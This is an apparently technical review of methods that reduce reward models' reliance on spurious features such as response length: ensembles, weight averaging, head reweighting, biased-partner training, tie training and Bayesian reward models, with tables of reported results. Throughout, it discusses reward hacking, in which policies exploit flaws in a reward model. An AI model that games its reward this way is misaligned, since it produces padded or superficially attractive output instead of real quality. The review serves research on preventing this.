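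Random swaps are also a mild form of noise because they don't favour any feature, but they may still push members towards the same shortcuts. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on human comparisons with some labels swapped at random. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped. At that point the labels contain no information, so the models seem to fall back on length when there is nothing better to learn. Accuracy was a weak warning sign, dropping by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and staying above 61% for one model with 30% swapped. Training an ensemble on noisy labels may therefore increase the members' shared reliance on length, which no combining rule can remove, as well as the errors specific to each member, which the rule can remove.

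The two studies also evaluated their policies differently. Coste and colleagues mainly tracked the evaluator's score over the course of training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each KL coefficient, and added PaLM 2's judgements and the search for hacks described earlier. They point out that a policy evaluated partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at its KL. But when Coste and colleagues extended one experiment from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, their ensembles still performed well, so short training is probably not the main explanation.

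The conservative rules lost most of their advantage with human labels. The table adds results for the other rules to the earlier best-of-n results for pretrain ensembles.

| Task | Size of each member | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 220 million | 72.1% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
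| Summaries | 3 billion | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 79.2% | 77.9% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 79.2% |

The mean did best in five of the six rows, and the minimum did worst in the same five. The differences are small, but this is the order to expect when private errors are of ordinary size. A search over 64 candidates also finds fewer extreme errors than one over 12,500.

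In reinforcement learning, the choice of members mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. In the dialogue task with the smallest models and a KL coefficient of 0.025, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean raised the evaluator's score for the finetune ensemble from 0.04 to 0.24, but lowered it for the pretrain ensemble from 1.22 to 0.64. Zhai and colleagues, however, found that over-optimisation with their diversified adapters stopped only once they penalised disagreement. A developer should probably start with the mean and try a penalty if the members' disagreement climbs during training.

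### How far to trust the disagreement

How well a penalty works depends on the uncertainty estimate it uses. *RewardUQ* compared four ways to produce this estimate: several small heads on a frozen network, several LoRA adapters, dropout (which switches off random parts of a network while it scores) and a Bayesian version of a single output layer. Each method puts an interval around a response's score. A comparison counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. With a good method, many of the correct comparisons are confident and few of the wrong ones are.

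No method was consistently best, and the model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the network frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs, than when it was a general language model. In an ensemble, however, the members then share any bias from that earlier training, as they do with the two-stage adapters of Zhang and colleagues. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

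The estimates looked well calibrated. Predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the error for the interval bounds was below 0.01. However, the second measure only counts bounds that are too tight, so an interval wide enough to cover every possibility would have zero error. *RewardUQ* also took both measurements on a fixed benchmark, while a penalty in reinforcement learning has to work on responses that the policy has found by searching for high scores. Zhai and colleagues saw ordinary adapters lose much of their usefulness on such responses.

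### Merging the members into one network

Weight averaging takes only one pass per response, whereas all the rules so far require a score from every member. In *WARM* (weight averaged reward models), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network, then average each weight across them to get a single reward model.

Averaging the weights of two networks normally produces a useless one, but it works here because fine-tuning moves the members only a short way from their common starting point. Networks with weights between those of the members are about as accurate as the members or slightly better. The members still need to differ, so Ramé and colleagues vary the data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and sometimes start from different stages of the earlier supervised fine-tuning. Weight averaging can't combine models from separate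 pretraining runs or different families, which are the most likely to have different faults.

When the weights are close together, the merged network's score is close to the mean of the members' scores. Ramé and colleagues argue that the remaining difference is useful. In their simplified model, each training run learns feature j with probability p_j. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a weight of p_j. Merging the networks averages both the layers that detect the feature and the output layer that rewards it. Each of these averages contributes a factor of p_j, so the feature's weight is p_j².

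Suppose one member in five has learned to reward a certain phrase. The mean keeps 20% of that bonus and the merged network keeps 4%. With merging, the response that fooled one member in the earlier table would score about 0.4, so the honest response would win. But merging keeps all of a length bonus that every member has learned, because its probability is 1 and 1 squared is 1. A real sign of quality that only a third of the runs pick up falls to a ninth of its weight, so merging can increase the relative influence of length. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on summary length, the merged model will probably do so too. They also note that a merged network has no disagreement to penalise.

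In the main experiment, the same large language model labelled pairs of Reddit summaries and later judged the trained policies, so the test couldn't reveal a bias in the labels. The work by Coste and colleagues has the same limitation. A policy trained on six merged models beat one trained on the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Merging ten models delayed the eventual decline but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the extra four were less accurate. The only ordinary ensemble in the comparison had two members, because running more takes more computing resources. Two merged models did better than that ensemble, but this doesn't show that merging beats an ensemble of five.

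Fu and Xue merge experts inside one model. They copy the feed-forward layers of a fine-tuned language model into eight experts, one of which is always active, while a router chooses among the other seven. They train the model on preferences, then average the experts' weights. The always-active expert makes up 75% of the average, and the method learns how to split the rest from 1,000 preference pairs. The merged model scores a batch in 0.38 seconds, compared with 1.54 seconds for an ensemble of four. Training takes about twice as long as for one ordinary model and half as long as for the ensemble.

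The merged model's policies were roughly as good as those from ensembles. With six routed experts active during training, GPT-4.1 nano rated the merged model's policy better than the policy trained on the ensemble's mean in 22% of cases, worse in 18%, and tied in the rest. With four active, it rated the merged model's policy better in 12% and worse in 17%. Both versions did better against policies trained with the ensemble's minimum or variance penalty than against the one trained on the mean. The evaluator's score still fell after its peak, and reward hacking returned when Fu and Xue cut the always-active expert's share to 10%. The experts all start as identical copies, so they are probably even less likely to learn different features than ensemble members with different seeds.

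At least one widely released family of models was trained using weight averaging of reward models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists an improved version of WARM among its reinforcement learning techniques and describes averaging the weights of reward models built from human feedback. The same training stage also used rewards from running code and from mathematics problems with known answers. The largest Gemma 3 model scored 1338 on a public leaderboard of human votes, against 1220 for its predecessor, but so much changed between the two that the gap doesn't show how much the merged reward models contributed.

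## Choosing among the members with a few new labels

The rules for combining scores described so far treat every member alike. Suppose one of five members has learned to score accuracy and the other four score length. A short, accurate summary gets 1 from the first member and 0 from the rest, while a long, inaccurate one gets 0 from the first and 1 from the rest. The averages are 0.2 and 0.8, so the ensemble picks the inaccurate one. The median does the same, and the minimum gives both summaries 0. A few new labels could identify the member that scores accuracy.

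### How DivDis picks a head

After DivDis trains its heads to disagree, it ranks the unlabelled cases by how much the heads' predictions differ, measured by the sum of |f_i(x) − f_j(x)| over all pairs of heads. A person labels the top-ranked cases, usually 16, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most right.

Choosing among the members takes very few labels. Lee and colleagues found that one label was enough to pick the better of two heads on images that joined a digit to a vehicle, while about 32 were needed when the cases were chosen at random. On photographs where the spurious feature was completely correlated with the label, their method, DivDis, did better with four labels than two alternatives did with 128. One alternative added the newly labelled photographs to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain a network's last layer.

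Lee and colleagues also show that a developer can sometimes choose without new labels. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Similarly, a reward model developer might read the responses each member ranks highest.

A label is hard to interpret when the two items in a pair differ in many ways. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) considers only pairs that differ in at most two features, and selects among them by the variance in ten ensemble members' predictions.

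### How many labels separate two members

A label helps a developer choose between two members only if they prefer different responses, because it then matches exactly one of them. Suppose one member scores accuracy, the other scores length, and raters agree with the accuracy member on a given share of these disagreements. The table shows how many labelled disagreements give at least a 95% chance that the accuracy member matches more labels than the length member, and how many random pairs a developer must label on average to collect them.

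| Raters side with the accuracy member | Disagreements needed | Random pairs if members disagree on 10% | Random pairs if members disagree on 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 75% of the time | 9 | 90 | 18 |
| 60% of the time | 67 | 670 | 134 |

If the developer labels only pairs on which the members disagree, the last two columns no longer differ. Finding nine disagreements still means scoring 90 pairs instead of 18, but scoring takes little compute. Label noise then matters most, and the noise in human preferences is probably closer to the lower rows than to the first.

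Lee and colleagues prove a general bound for random labels. To pick the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to label

2(ln 2N + ln(1/δ)) / Δ²

cases, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best. With two heads, perfect labels and 95% confidence, this gives 877 labels for a gap of 10 percentage points and 36 for a gap of 50. These numbers are far above the first row of the table, partly because the proof ignores the fact that both heads face the same cases. The bound is more informative about the number of heads, since going from 2 to 100 less than doubles the labels required.

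### Weighting a hundred heads

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), first titled *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, keeps all the heads and changes how much weight each one gets. Its method, HyRe, puts 100 small heads on one network. Each head is the sum of a fixed random function and a trainable one. Training makes the trainable function compensate for the random one on the labelled comparisons, but the heads can keep their random differences where those comparisons provide little evidence.

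HyRe then adapts the ensemble to a new user or type of task as follows.

1. Give each of the K heads a weight of 1/K.
2. Choose an unlabelled pair, either at random or because the heads disagree on it, and ask for a label.
3. Count how many of the labelled pairs each head has ranked wrongly so far.
4. Set each head's weight in proportion to e^(−mistakes), and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the labels run out, then score new responses with the weighted average.

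The network's parameters don't change. Each mistake a head makes divides its weight by about 2.7. In the example with one accuracy member and four length members, suppose the two kinds of member disagree on every labelled pair and the label always favours accuracy. The accuracy member then has 40% of the weight after one label, 65% after two and 97% after five. If only one head in 100 had learned accuracy, it would need five such labels to outweigh the others.

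Counting mistakes also limits the damage from a wrong label. Under the usual Bayesian update, a head that assigned the labelled response a 1% probability would lose 99% of its weight relative to a head that was certain of that response, even if the label was wrong. With ten labels, counting mistakes gave 71.3% accuracy on one set of questions a model should refuse to answer, compared with 62.3% for the log-probability version.

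Lee, Williams and colleagues added heads to three existing reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of preference datasets covering chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives overall accuracy.

| Base model | Original | Equal weights | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 84.5% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
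| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% |

The label counts are per dataset, and HyRe fits separate weights for each dataset. The original models use the same scoring function on every dataset, so HyRe has an advantage in the comparison. Weighting the members equally never beat the original model, which suggests that the gains came from the new labels.

The results are weaker in RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category, which is the most relevant to spurious features because it includes pairs whose worse answer is superficially attractive. With ten labels, the two Gemma ensembles scored 72.5% and 74.7% there, below the original models' 75.2% and 77.2%. The Llama ensemble improved slightly, from 88.6% to 89.3%.

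HyRe also helped only a little when the ensemble selected summaries. In a best-of-n test on human-rated summaries, the ensemble's choice won 61.4% of comparisons when the members had equal weights and 63.5% after HyRe reweighted them using 16 labels. This test used a fixed set of summaries, so it doesn't show what happens when a policy trains against the reweighted score.

Choosing a single head seems to be a mistake when the heads are this similar. With 20 labels, putting almost all the weight on one head gave 92.9% accuracy on a selection of RewardBench datasets, while the standard weights gave 93.7%. The standard weights were spread over the equivalent of 43 heads on average, so they kept some of the benefit of averaging. Selecting pairs to label by disagreement didn't help much either. After 40 labels, random selection reached 88.8% and the two active methods reached 89.0% and 89.8%.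 DivDis gained far more from active selection, probably because its heads had learned clearly different features and its labels were cleaner.

### Training better heads and allowing negative weights

In later work, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) change both the heads and the weighting rule. Their method, *MiCRo*, trains several reward heads on comparisons that reflect different standards, such as helpfulness and verbosity. A small network learns to weight the heads according to the prompt, and is then adjusted using a few more labels with context about the user. Once trained, it can weight the heads in new contexts without more labels, whereas HyRe needs labelled examples from each target. Shen and colleagues report that MiCRo performed about as well as test-time methods, a group that includes HyRe. MiCRo learns different heads because its labels conflict, so if accuracy and length were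 completely correlated in the training data, training would not push the heads to separate them.

HyRe's weights can't be negative, which limits what it can recover. Suppose member A scores accuracy plus length and member B scores only length. Every weighted average of the two rewards length, but A minus B scores accuracy alone. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) allows such subtractions and fits the weights on 200 examples with known answers. It uses four small language models to score candidate solutions to school mathematics problems. The fitted weights, some of which were negative, raised accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points over equal weights when one of the three weaker models wrote the candidates, but made no difference when the strongest did.

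*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) updates a small set of the model's own weights using a user's preference pairs. This could capture a preference that no fixed head has learned, but a few bad labels can also do more harm.

### One answer about a coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts on the left and has to avoid monsters and lava to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. On new levels with the coin elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the right-hand wall. They did so less often if the coin had been elsewhere in some training levels.

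*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied ACE to this problem. The agent explored 50 new levels without reward information. ACE compared images from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one for reaching the coin. A person can then look at two images, each with a high score under one candidate, and say which shows success. After that single answer, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen candidate.

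The final agent reached the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent and 55.5% for one that always moved or jumped to the right. The experiment didn't include an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it's unclear how many of the remaining failures came from errors in the learned reward and how many from the difficulty of the game. One answer was enough because there were only two candidates and anyone can tell a coin from a wall, whereas judging which of two summaries is more accurate requires reading the original post.

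### Keeping both candidates

If nobody is available to answer, the agent can pursue both candidate rewards. A CoinRun agent that maximised their average reached the coin in 65.4% of levels. Averaging works reasonably well here because an agent can often get the coin and reach the wall in the same level.

It works less well when the two goals compete for resources. Armstrong has suggested maximising a more conservative mix, such as log R1 + log R2. In his example, an AI learns from videos of happy people, and the data fit both "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people". He expects maximising the mix to produce many videos, but also many happy people.

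The logarithm protects the second goal. Suppose a unit of effort makes one person happy or produces ten videos. The average of the two rewards is highest when all the effort goes into videos. With the logarithms, an even split is best, however many videos a unit produces. Neither goal can be neglected, because either term falls without limit as its reward approaches zero.

Reward-model scores can be negative, so a developer needs to convert them before adding them together. The developer could use each member's probability that a response beats a typical one. With one accuracy member and one length member, the policy would then tend to write summaries that are both accurate and long. The summaries would be padded because the developer doesn't know which reward was meant. With four length members in the sum, length would count four times, and in the example of divided effort it would get 80%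 of the effort. The mix should therefore include each distinct candidate only once.

### When the members or the labellers are wrong

If no member has learned the intended feature, new labels can only identify the least bad member, which may score well by chance when there are few labels. If 100 heads guess independently on nine labelled pairs, there is an 86% chance that at least one gets eight or more right. Heads on one network are not fully independent, but the developer should still test the chosen head or weights on fresh labels.

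In some of HyRe's tests, the heads seem not to have covered the target. On comparisons about harmlessness, reweighting raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while fine-tuning on such comparisons reached 73.3%. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups can mislead a toxicity classifier, worst-group accuracy was 58.1% with or without HyRe. A method that used group labels during training reached 70.0%. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that reweighting suits differences in people's preferences better than other kinds of distribution shift.

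Labelling only the pairs on which the members disagree can hide an error they all share. If all the members reward length, they may disagree mainly about other things, and the developer will rarely request labels for pairs where length misleads them all. Some of the labels should therefore go to pairs chosen at random, whether or not the members agree on them.

Raters who share the bias are a worse problem, because collecting more labels makes the wrong choice more likely. If raters prefer the longer, less accurate summary in 60% of the disagreements, 67 labels give a 95% chance of choosing the member that relies on length. New labels from the same kind of rater, working equally quickly, are likely to repeat any bias in the original comparisons. A smaller set of labels from people who check each summary against the original post would be more useful.

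## When the spurious feature is known in advance

The methods so far try to expose spurious features that the developer hasn't named. But developers already suspect length, and a program can count words. They can use that knowledge by training the main reward model in an ensemble with a deliberately biased model, such as one that sees only the length of each response. The biased model accounts for whatever length can predict, so the main model gains little by learning it too. After training, the developer uses the main model alone.

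### How the biased partner works

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used this method on language-understanding tasks. They first train the biased model and freeze it. If it gives the possible answers probabilities b and the main model gives them p, the ensemble's prediction is

softmax(log p + log b)

The ensemble, called a product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the products to sum to 1. At this stage, training updates only the main model, using a loss computed from the ensemble's prediction.

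A preference pair has two possible answers. With Bradley-Terry probabilities, multiplying and rescaling is the same as adding the two models' score differences:

P(y2 preferred to y1) = sigmoid(Δ_main + Δ_biased)

where each Δ is a model's score for y2 minus its score for y1.

Suppose that when two summaries differ in length by 15 words, the longer one is preferred 75% of the time. The length-only model scores the longer summary 1.1 higher, which corresponds to a 75% chance of being preferred. Before training, the main model scores both summaries the same. The loss gradient that pushes the main model's scores apart has a magnitude of 1 minus the predicted probability of the preferred summary. If the longer summary is preferred, this magnitude is 0.5 when the main model trains alone and 0.25 when it trains with the length-only model, because the ensemble already gives that summary a 75% chance.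 If the shorter summary is preferred, the ensemble gives it only a 25% chance, so the magnitude is 0.75.

| Outcome | Share of pairs | Push without the partner | Push with the partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer summary wins | 75% | 0.5 towards longer | 0.25 towards longer |
| Shorter summary wins | 25% | 0.5 towards shorter | 0.75 towards shorter |
| Average | | 0.25 towards longer | 0 |

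Training no longer pushes the main model to start rewarding length. It still pushes the model to reward accuracy when accuracy helps predict the winner among pairs with the same difference in length.

The method depends on the pairs in which the shorter summary is preferred. If length and accuracy were perfectly correlated, the length-only model would predict the preferred summary in every pair with near certainty, and the main model would learn almost nothing about either feature.

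### How the partner can overcorrect

Clark and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that the spurious feature and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. This assumption fails for summaries, because those that cover more also tend to be longer.

Suppose raters choose the more accurate summary 90% of the time, whatever its length, and the more accurate summary is the longer one in 75% of pairs. The longer summary then wins 70% of the time, so the length-only model scores it 0.85 higher. But the ensemble predicts best when it gives the more accurate summary a 90% chance of winning regardless of length, so the main model has to cancel the length-only model's contribution. It learns a bonus of 2.2 for accuracy and a penalty of 0.85 for length. Used alone, the main model gives the longer of two equally accurate summaries only a 30% chance of winning, even though length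 didn't affect the raters' choices.

Clark and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in a synthetic test. A token at the start of a sentence usually indicated which of three answers was correct, and a second token marked the cases where the first was random. In those cases, the main model gave the indicated answer an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

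To address this, Clark and colleagues multiply log b by a non-negative weight g(x), which the model learns for each example. In the synthetic test, this raised the result from 22.5% to 34.5%. The main model can still set g to zero and learn the bias itself, so another version adds a penalty to discourage this. They tuned the penalty on the test data, so that version's results are somewhat optimistic.

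The method also worked on more natural tasks. In one, a model answered questions about images, and the most common answers to each type of question changed between training and test. The method raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, compared with 3 in earlier work. It also gained 9 points on a reading-comprehension test with distracting sentences.

### A biased partner for reward models

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) applied the product of experts to length bias in reward models, training both experts at once. The main expert is a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the biased expert is one with 560 million. The biased expert reads the response with random noise added to the numbers that represent each token, which blurs the meaning but leaves the number of tokens visible. Its small size and higher learning rate should also make it favour simple patterns.

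The formula in this paper takes logarithms of the reward scores themselves, but scores can be negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. The version that matches Clark and colleagues' method adds the score differences, as above.

Training the reward model alongside a biased one, as a product of experts, reduced the growth in answer length but did not stop it. On one dataset, reinforcement learning made a policy's answers 34% longer on average with an ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the product of experts. On a second dataset, the figures were 36% and 16%. Shen and colleagues also had people compare a limited sample of answers from the two policies. They preferred those from the policy trained with the product of experts 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

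The effect on the reward models themselves was uneven. The rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.39 to 0.24 in the most biased of three models, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 in another. None of the three penalised length overall afterwards.

The biased expert also probably learned some real signs of quality, not just length. Shen and colleagues found that at four model sizes, its accuracy in predicting human preferences was always within one percentage point of the main expert's, with 66.7% against 67.5% at the largest size. A model that responded only to length would be unlikely to do so well. Giving the biased expert only the word count would avoid this problem, but not the overcorrection described above.

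### Training on pairs of equal quality

A developer can also change the training data instead of the model. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (ICML 2026) proposes tie training, which keeps the same loss function but adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. The developer either labels the winner of each pair at random or includes the pair twice, with each response winning once.

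Suppose a reward model gives a 66-word summary a lead of 0.72 over an equally good 30-word one, or a 67% chance of winning. If the random label favours the longer summary, the loss gradient raises the lead with a strength of 0.33, and if it favours the shorter one, the gradient lowers the lead with a strength of 0.67. On average, the lead is pushed down with a strength of 0.17, and this push disappears only when the lead reaches zero. Both summaries are equally accurate, so training on this pair doesn't affect the reward for accuracy.

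The paper's main experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and scores each response by the change in its log-probability. The model had to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance to a convention centre, star rating and amenities determined a hotel's true value. Irrelevant details, such as the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, had a correlation of 0.99 with that value in training. The tests kept this correlation, suppressed it or reversed it.

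| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation suppressed | Correlation reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in spurious features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ a lot in spurious features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models with ties were trained on more data in total, but that can't explain the ten-point gap between the two kinds of tie in the last column. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the number of ordinary pairs rose from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, that accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs.

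With a correlation of 0.99, very few pairs contradict the spurious features, so a biased partner would probably have worked poorly here. Ties supply the missing evidence, and they can also reduce reliance on features that nobody has named, as long as some tied pairs differ in them. A developer could instead collect pairs in which the better response is shorter. Each such pair is more informative than a tie, but this approach works only for features the developer can name and measure.

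The difficult part is knowing that two responses are equally good. If a hurried rater calls two answers equal because both look convincing, the tie can't teach the model to ignore whatever made them look convincing. Careful raters can supply better ties, but these reduce reliance only on features that mislead hurried raters and not careful ones. Asking raters to pick a winner between nearly equal answers would be worse, since a small bias could decide most of the labels.

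### Choosing which ties to train on

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of ties needed. They first train a model on ordinary pairs and measure how large a lead it gives one response over the other in each tie. The model learns nothing from a tie with no lead, so they keep the ties with the largest leads and train a new model from the original starting point. Under their simplifying assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie with lead m is proportional to m · tanh(m/2). A tie with a lead of 0.72 has about 50 times the expected benefit of one with a lead of 0.1.

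On a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second task, the safe response was always the right choice, and in training it usually contained more emojis. When the safe response contained fewer emojis in the test, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. Selecting by lead needed 300 ties on the hotel task and 500 on the emoji task to beat 750 random ones. Another method, which uses more compute to estimate each tie's influence from gradients, did about as well on the hotel task and worse on the emoji task.

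These ties came from editing the preferred response, for example by deleting its emojis. The developer therefore needs an edit that changes only the spurious feature. Deleting emojis is easy, but cutting a summary from 66 words to 30 without losing content is often impossible. Moya and colleagues haven't tested the method on natural preference data, and they leave open how many ties to use.

### Single models that look for the irrelevant part

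Other recent reward models are designed to separate quality from spurious features without those features being specified. In the factored causal reward model that Yang and colleagues proposed in January 2026, the network encodes each response as two lists of numbers, and the reward depends only on the first. An extra head predicts the preference from the second list, and training changes the network to make those predictions fail. A loss term makes the two lists together preserve the network's original representation, and penalties limit how much information each list carries.

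In theory, this objective has a weakness. If length predicts preference, the extra head can use it, so training should move length out of the second list and towards the one that sets the reward. The experimental results were better than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred responses in training and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was the preferred one 94% of the time. They then tested on pairs where the phrase was equally common on both sides. An ordinary reward model was right on 59.2% of them, 11.4 points lower than when it was trained and tested without the phrase. The factored model was right on 70.6%, a drop of 1.7 points. The limits on information may explain this, since accuracy on the same test fell to 46.0% without them.

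The factored model also beat two methods that need the developer to name the spurious feature. ODIN, which uses separate heads for quality and length, scored 66.7% on the planted phrase, and a penalty that discourages scores from depending on the named feature scored 67.1%. On mathematics problems, the factored model's average score varied less with length than either method's. Yang and colleagues did not compare the factored model with an ensemble.

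*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison. Its model multiplies the strength of each of 1,024 factors in a response by a weight that is the same for all responses, then adds the results to get the reward. Strengths and weights cannot be negative, and the model learns a probability distribution for each, with a prior that favours values near zero. This is meant to leave few factors in use and give spurious ones little weight. The ensemble averaged three ordinary reward models with different seeds. The table shows accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 40,000 comparisons.

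| Reward model | Held-out comparisons | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ordinary model | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.5% |
| Average of three seeds | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 65.2% |
| Bayesian model | 74.2% | 83.6% | 75.2% | 72.5% |

The Bayesian model also beat the ensemble on all four datasets with a second base model, and with ten times as many comparisons. But Duan and colleagues gave their model a learning rate five times the baselines', which may account for part of the gap. Members that differ only in their seeds also make the weakest kind of ensemble, as experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues showed.

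The comparison covers only accuracy. Duan and colleagues measured reliance on length separately, on a benchmark whose worse responses are deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 in an ordinary model to 0.12 in theirs, but accuracy rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%. Their model still scored the worse response higher in most pairs, so a low correlation with length doesn't mean a reward model measures quality well.

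### Choosing between a targeted fix and an ensemble

The methods differ a great deal in what they ask of the developer, but all of them cost less than training several reward models.

| Method | What the developer needs | Extra training | Compared with an averaging ensemble? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of experts | A model limited to the bias, and labels that sometimes contradict it | One small model | No |
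| Tie training | Pairs known to be equally good | The added pairs | No |
| Selective Tie Learning | An edit that changes only the spurious feature | A first training run, then a second with the chosen ties | No |
| Factored causal model | No knowledge of the feature | About 5% more time | No |
| Bayesian model | No knowledge of the feature | 1% to 8% more time | Yes, and it was more accurate |

With only one weak comparison available, the choice between a targeted fix and averaging has to rest mostly on which errors each method can reduce. A targeted fix reduces an error that all the members share, while averaging reduces the errors specific to each member. Suppose a single model's error variance is 1, and a fix removes half of the shared part. The formula for the variance of an average then gives these results.

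| Approach | Error variance if 60% is shared | Error variance if 10% is shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model with the fix | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Five members without the fix | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Five members with the fix | 0.38 | 0.23 |

When the ensemble members share most of their errors, a single correction for the known spurious feature helps about as much as adding four members, and doing both works much better than doing either alone. When the members share few errors, nearly all of the improvement comes from the ensemble.

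A developer can test whether ensemble members share a preference for length by padding a few hundred responses without adding content and scoring both versions with every member. If all the members prefer the padded versions, averaging their scores won't help, and the targeted fix should come first. Ties are the better fix if the developer can make or find pairs of equal quality, especially when the labels rarely favour the shorter response. Otherwise, it's worth trying a length-only partner and then checking that the main model hasn't started to penalise length. If only some members prefer the padded versions, or if the developer doesn't know which features to worry about, the ensemble is the better use of the budget.

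Developers who have the resources for both should apply the fix to every member and then average. The ensemble is still useful when the fix works, because removing one bias can lead the policy to exploit another. But if a length-only partner overcorrects, every member will penalise length, and averaging will not reduce the penalty. None of these papers tested the combination.

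## Testing whether reliance on spurious features has fallen

A reward model can do well on one test of reliance on length and badly on another, as the Bayesian model described above did. A developer therefore needs several tests to find out whether an ensemble has helped. They are listed roughly in order of the resources they require.

1. Measure accuracy on held-out comparisons that resemble the training data.
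2. Edit one spurious feature of a response, keep everything else the same, and compare the two scores.
3. Measure accuracy on pairs in which the usual correlation is missing or reversed.
4. Use the reward model for best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and have a separate evaluator judge the resulting responses.
5. Count features such as length, lists and expressed confidence in those responses as training proceeds.

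### Tests on fixed responses

Held-out accuracy shows whether the reward model has learned the task, and a large drop after a change is a good reason to abandon that change. Accuracy can't show reliance on length, because a length bonus also raises accuracy wherever longer responses are usually preferred. It also only roughly predicts the quality of the policy that training will produce. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The rank correlation between a model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality.

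Comparing a reward model's scores for a response before and after an edit measures reliance directly. If a summary scores 0.72 points higher after someone pads it with 36 empty words, the model gives about 0.02 points per word. It is hard to change only the feature being tested. *DynaCF* (2026), a method that weights training examples according to how such edits change a reward model's scores, rejects edits that share too few tokens with the original. Its thresholds are stricter for mathematics and code, where edits must also preserve every number. It shortens a preferred response only if that response is much longer than the rejected one. When no edit passes these checks, the method records a sensitivity of zero. This is a safe default for training, but a test that used it would count untested responses as unbiased, so testers should exclude these cases and report how many there were.

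Language models can write the edits, but *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats the results as approximations because a rewrite may also change other attributes. As a control, the same model can paraphrase each response without changing its length. If paraphrasing alone moves the score by 0.3 points, a tester should not attribute the whole 0.72 to padding. Plotting score against length for unedited responses, as Yang and colleagues do for mathematics solutions, takes less work, but the results are harder to interpret because long and short responses may also differ in quality.

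For the third test, the developer compares a reward model's accuracy on pairs whose better response is longer with its accuracy on pairs whose better response is shorter. If the two kinds of pair are equally difficult, a model that ignores length should be about equally accurate on both, while a model that favours longer responses is less accurate when the better response is shorter. The developer needs both accuracies because a model that has learned to penalise length also does well on pairs whose better response is shorter. RM-Bench, a public benchmark, includes pairs whose worse response has the more appealing length or formatting, and the tie-training experiments described earlier reversed their correlations in the same way.

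### A length penalty with side effects

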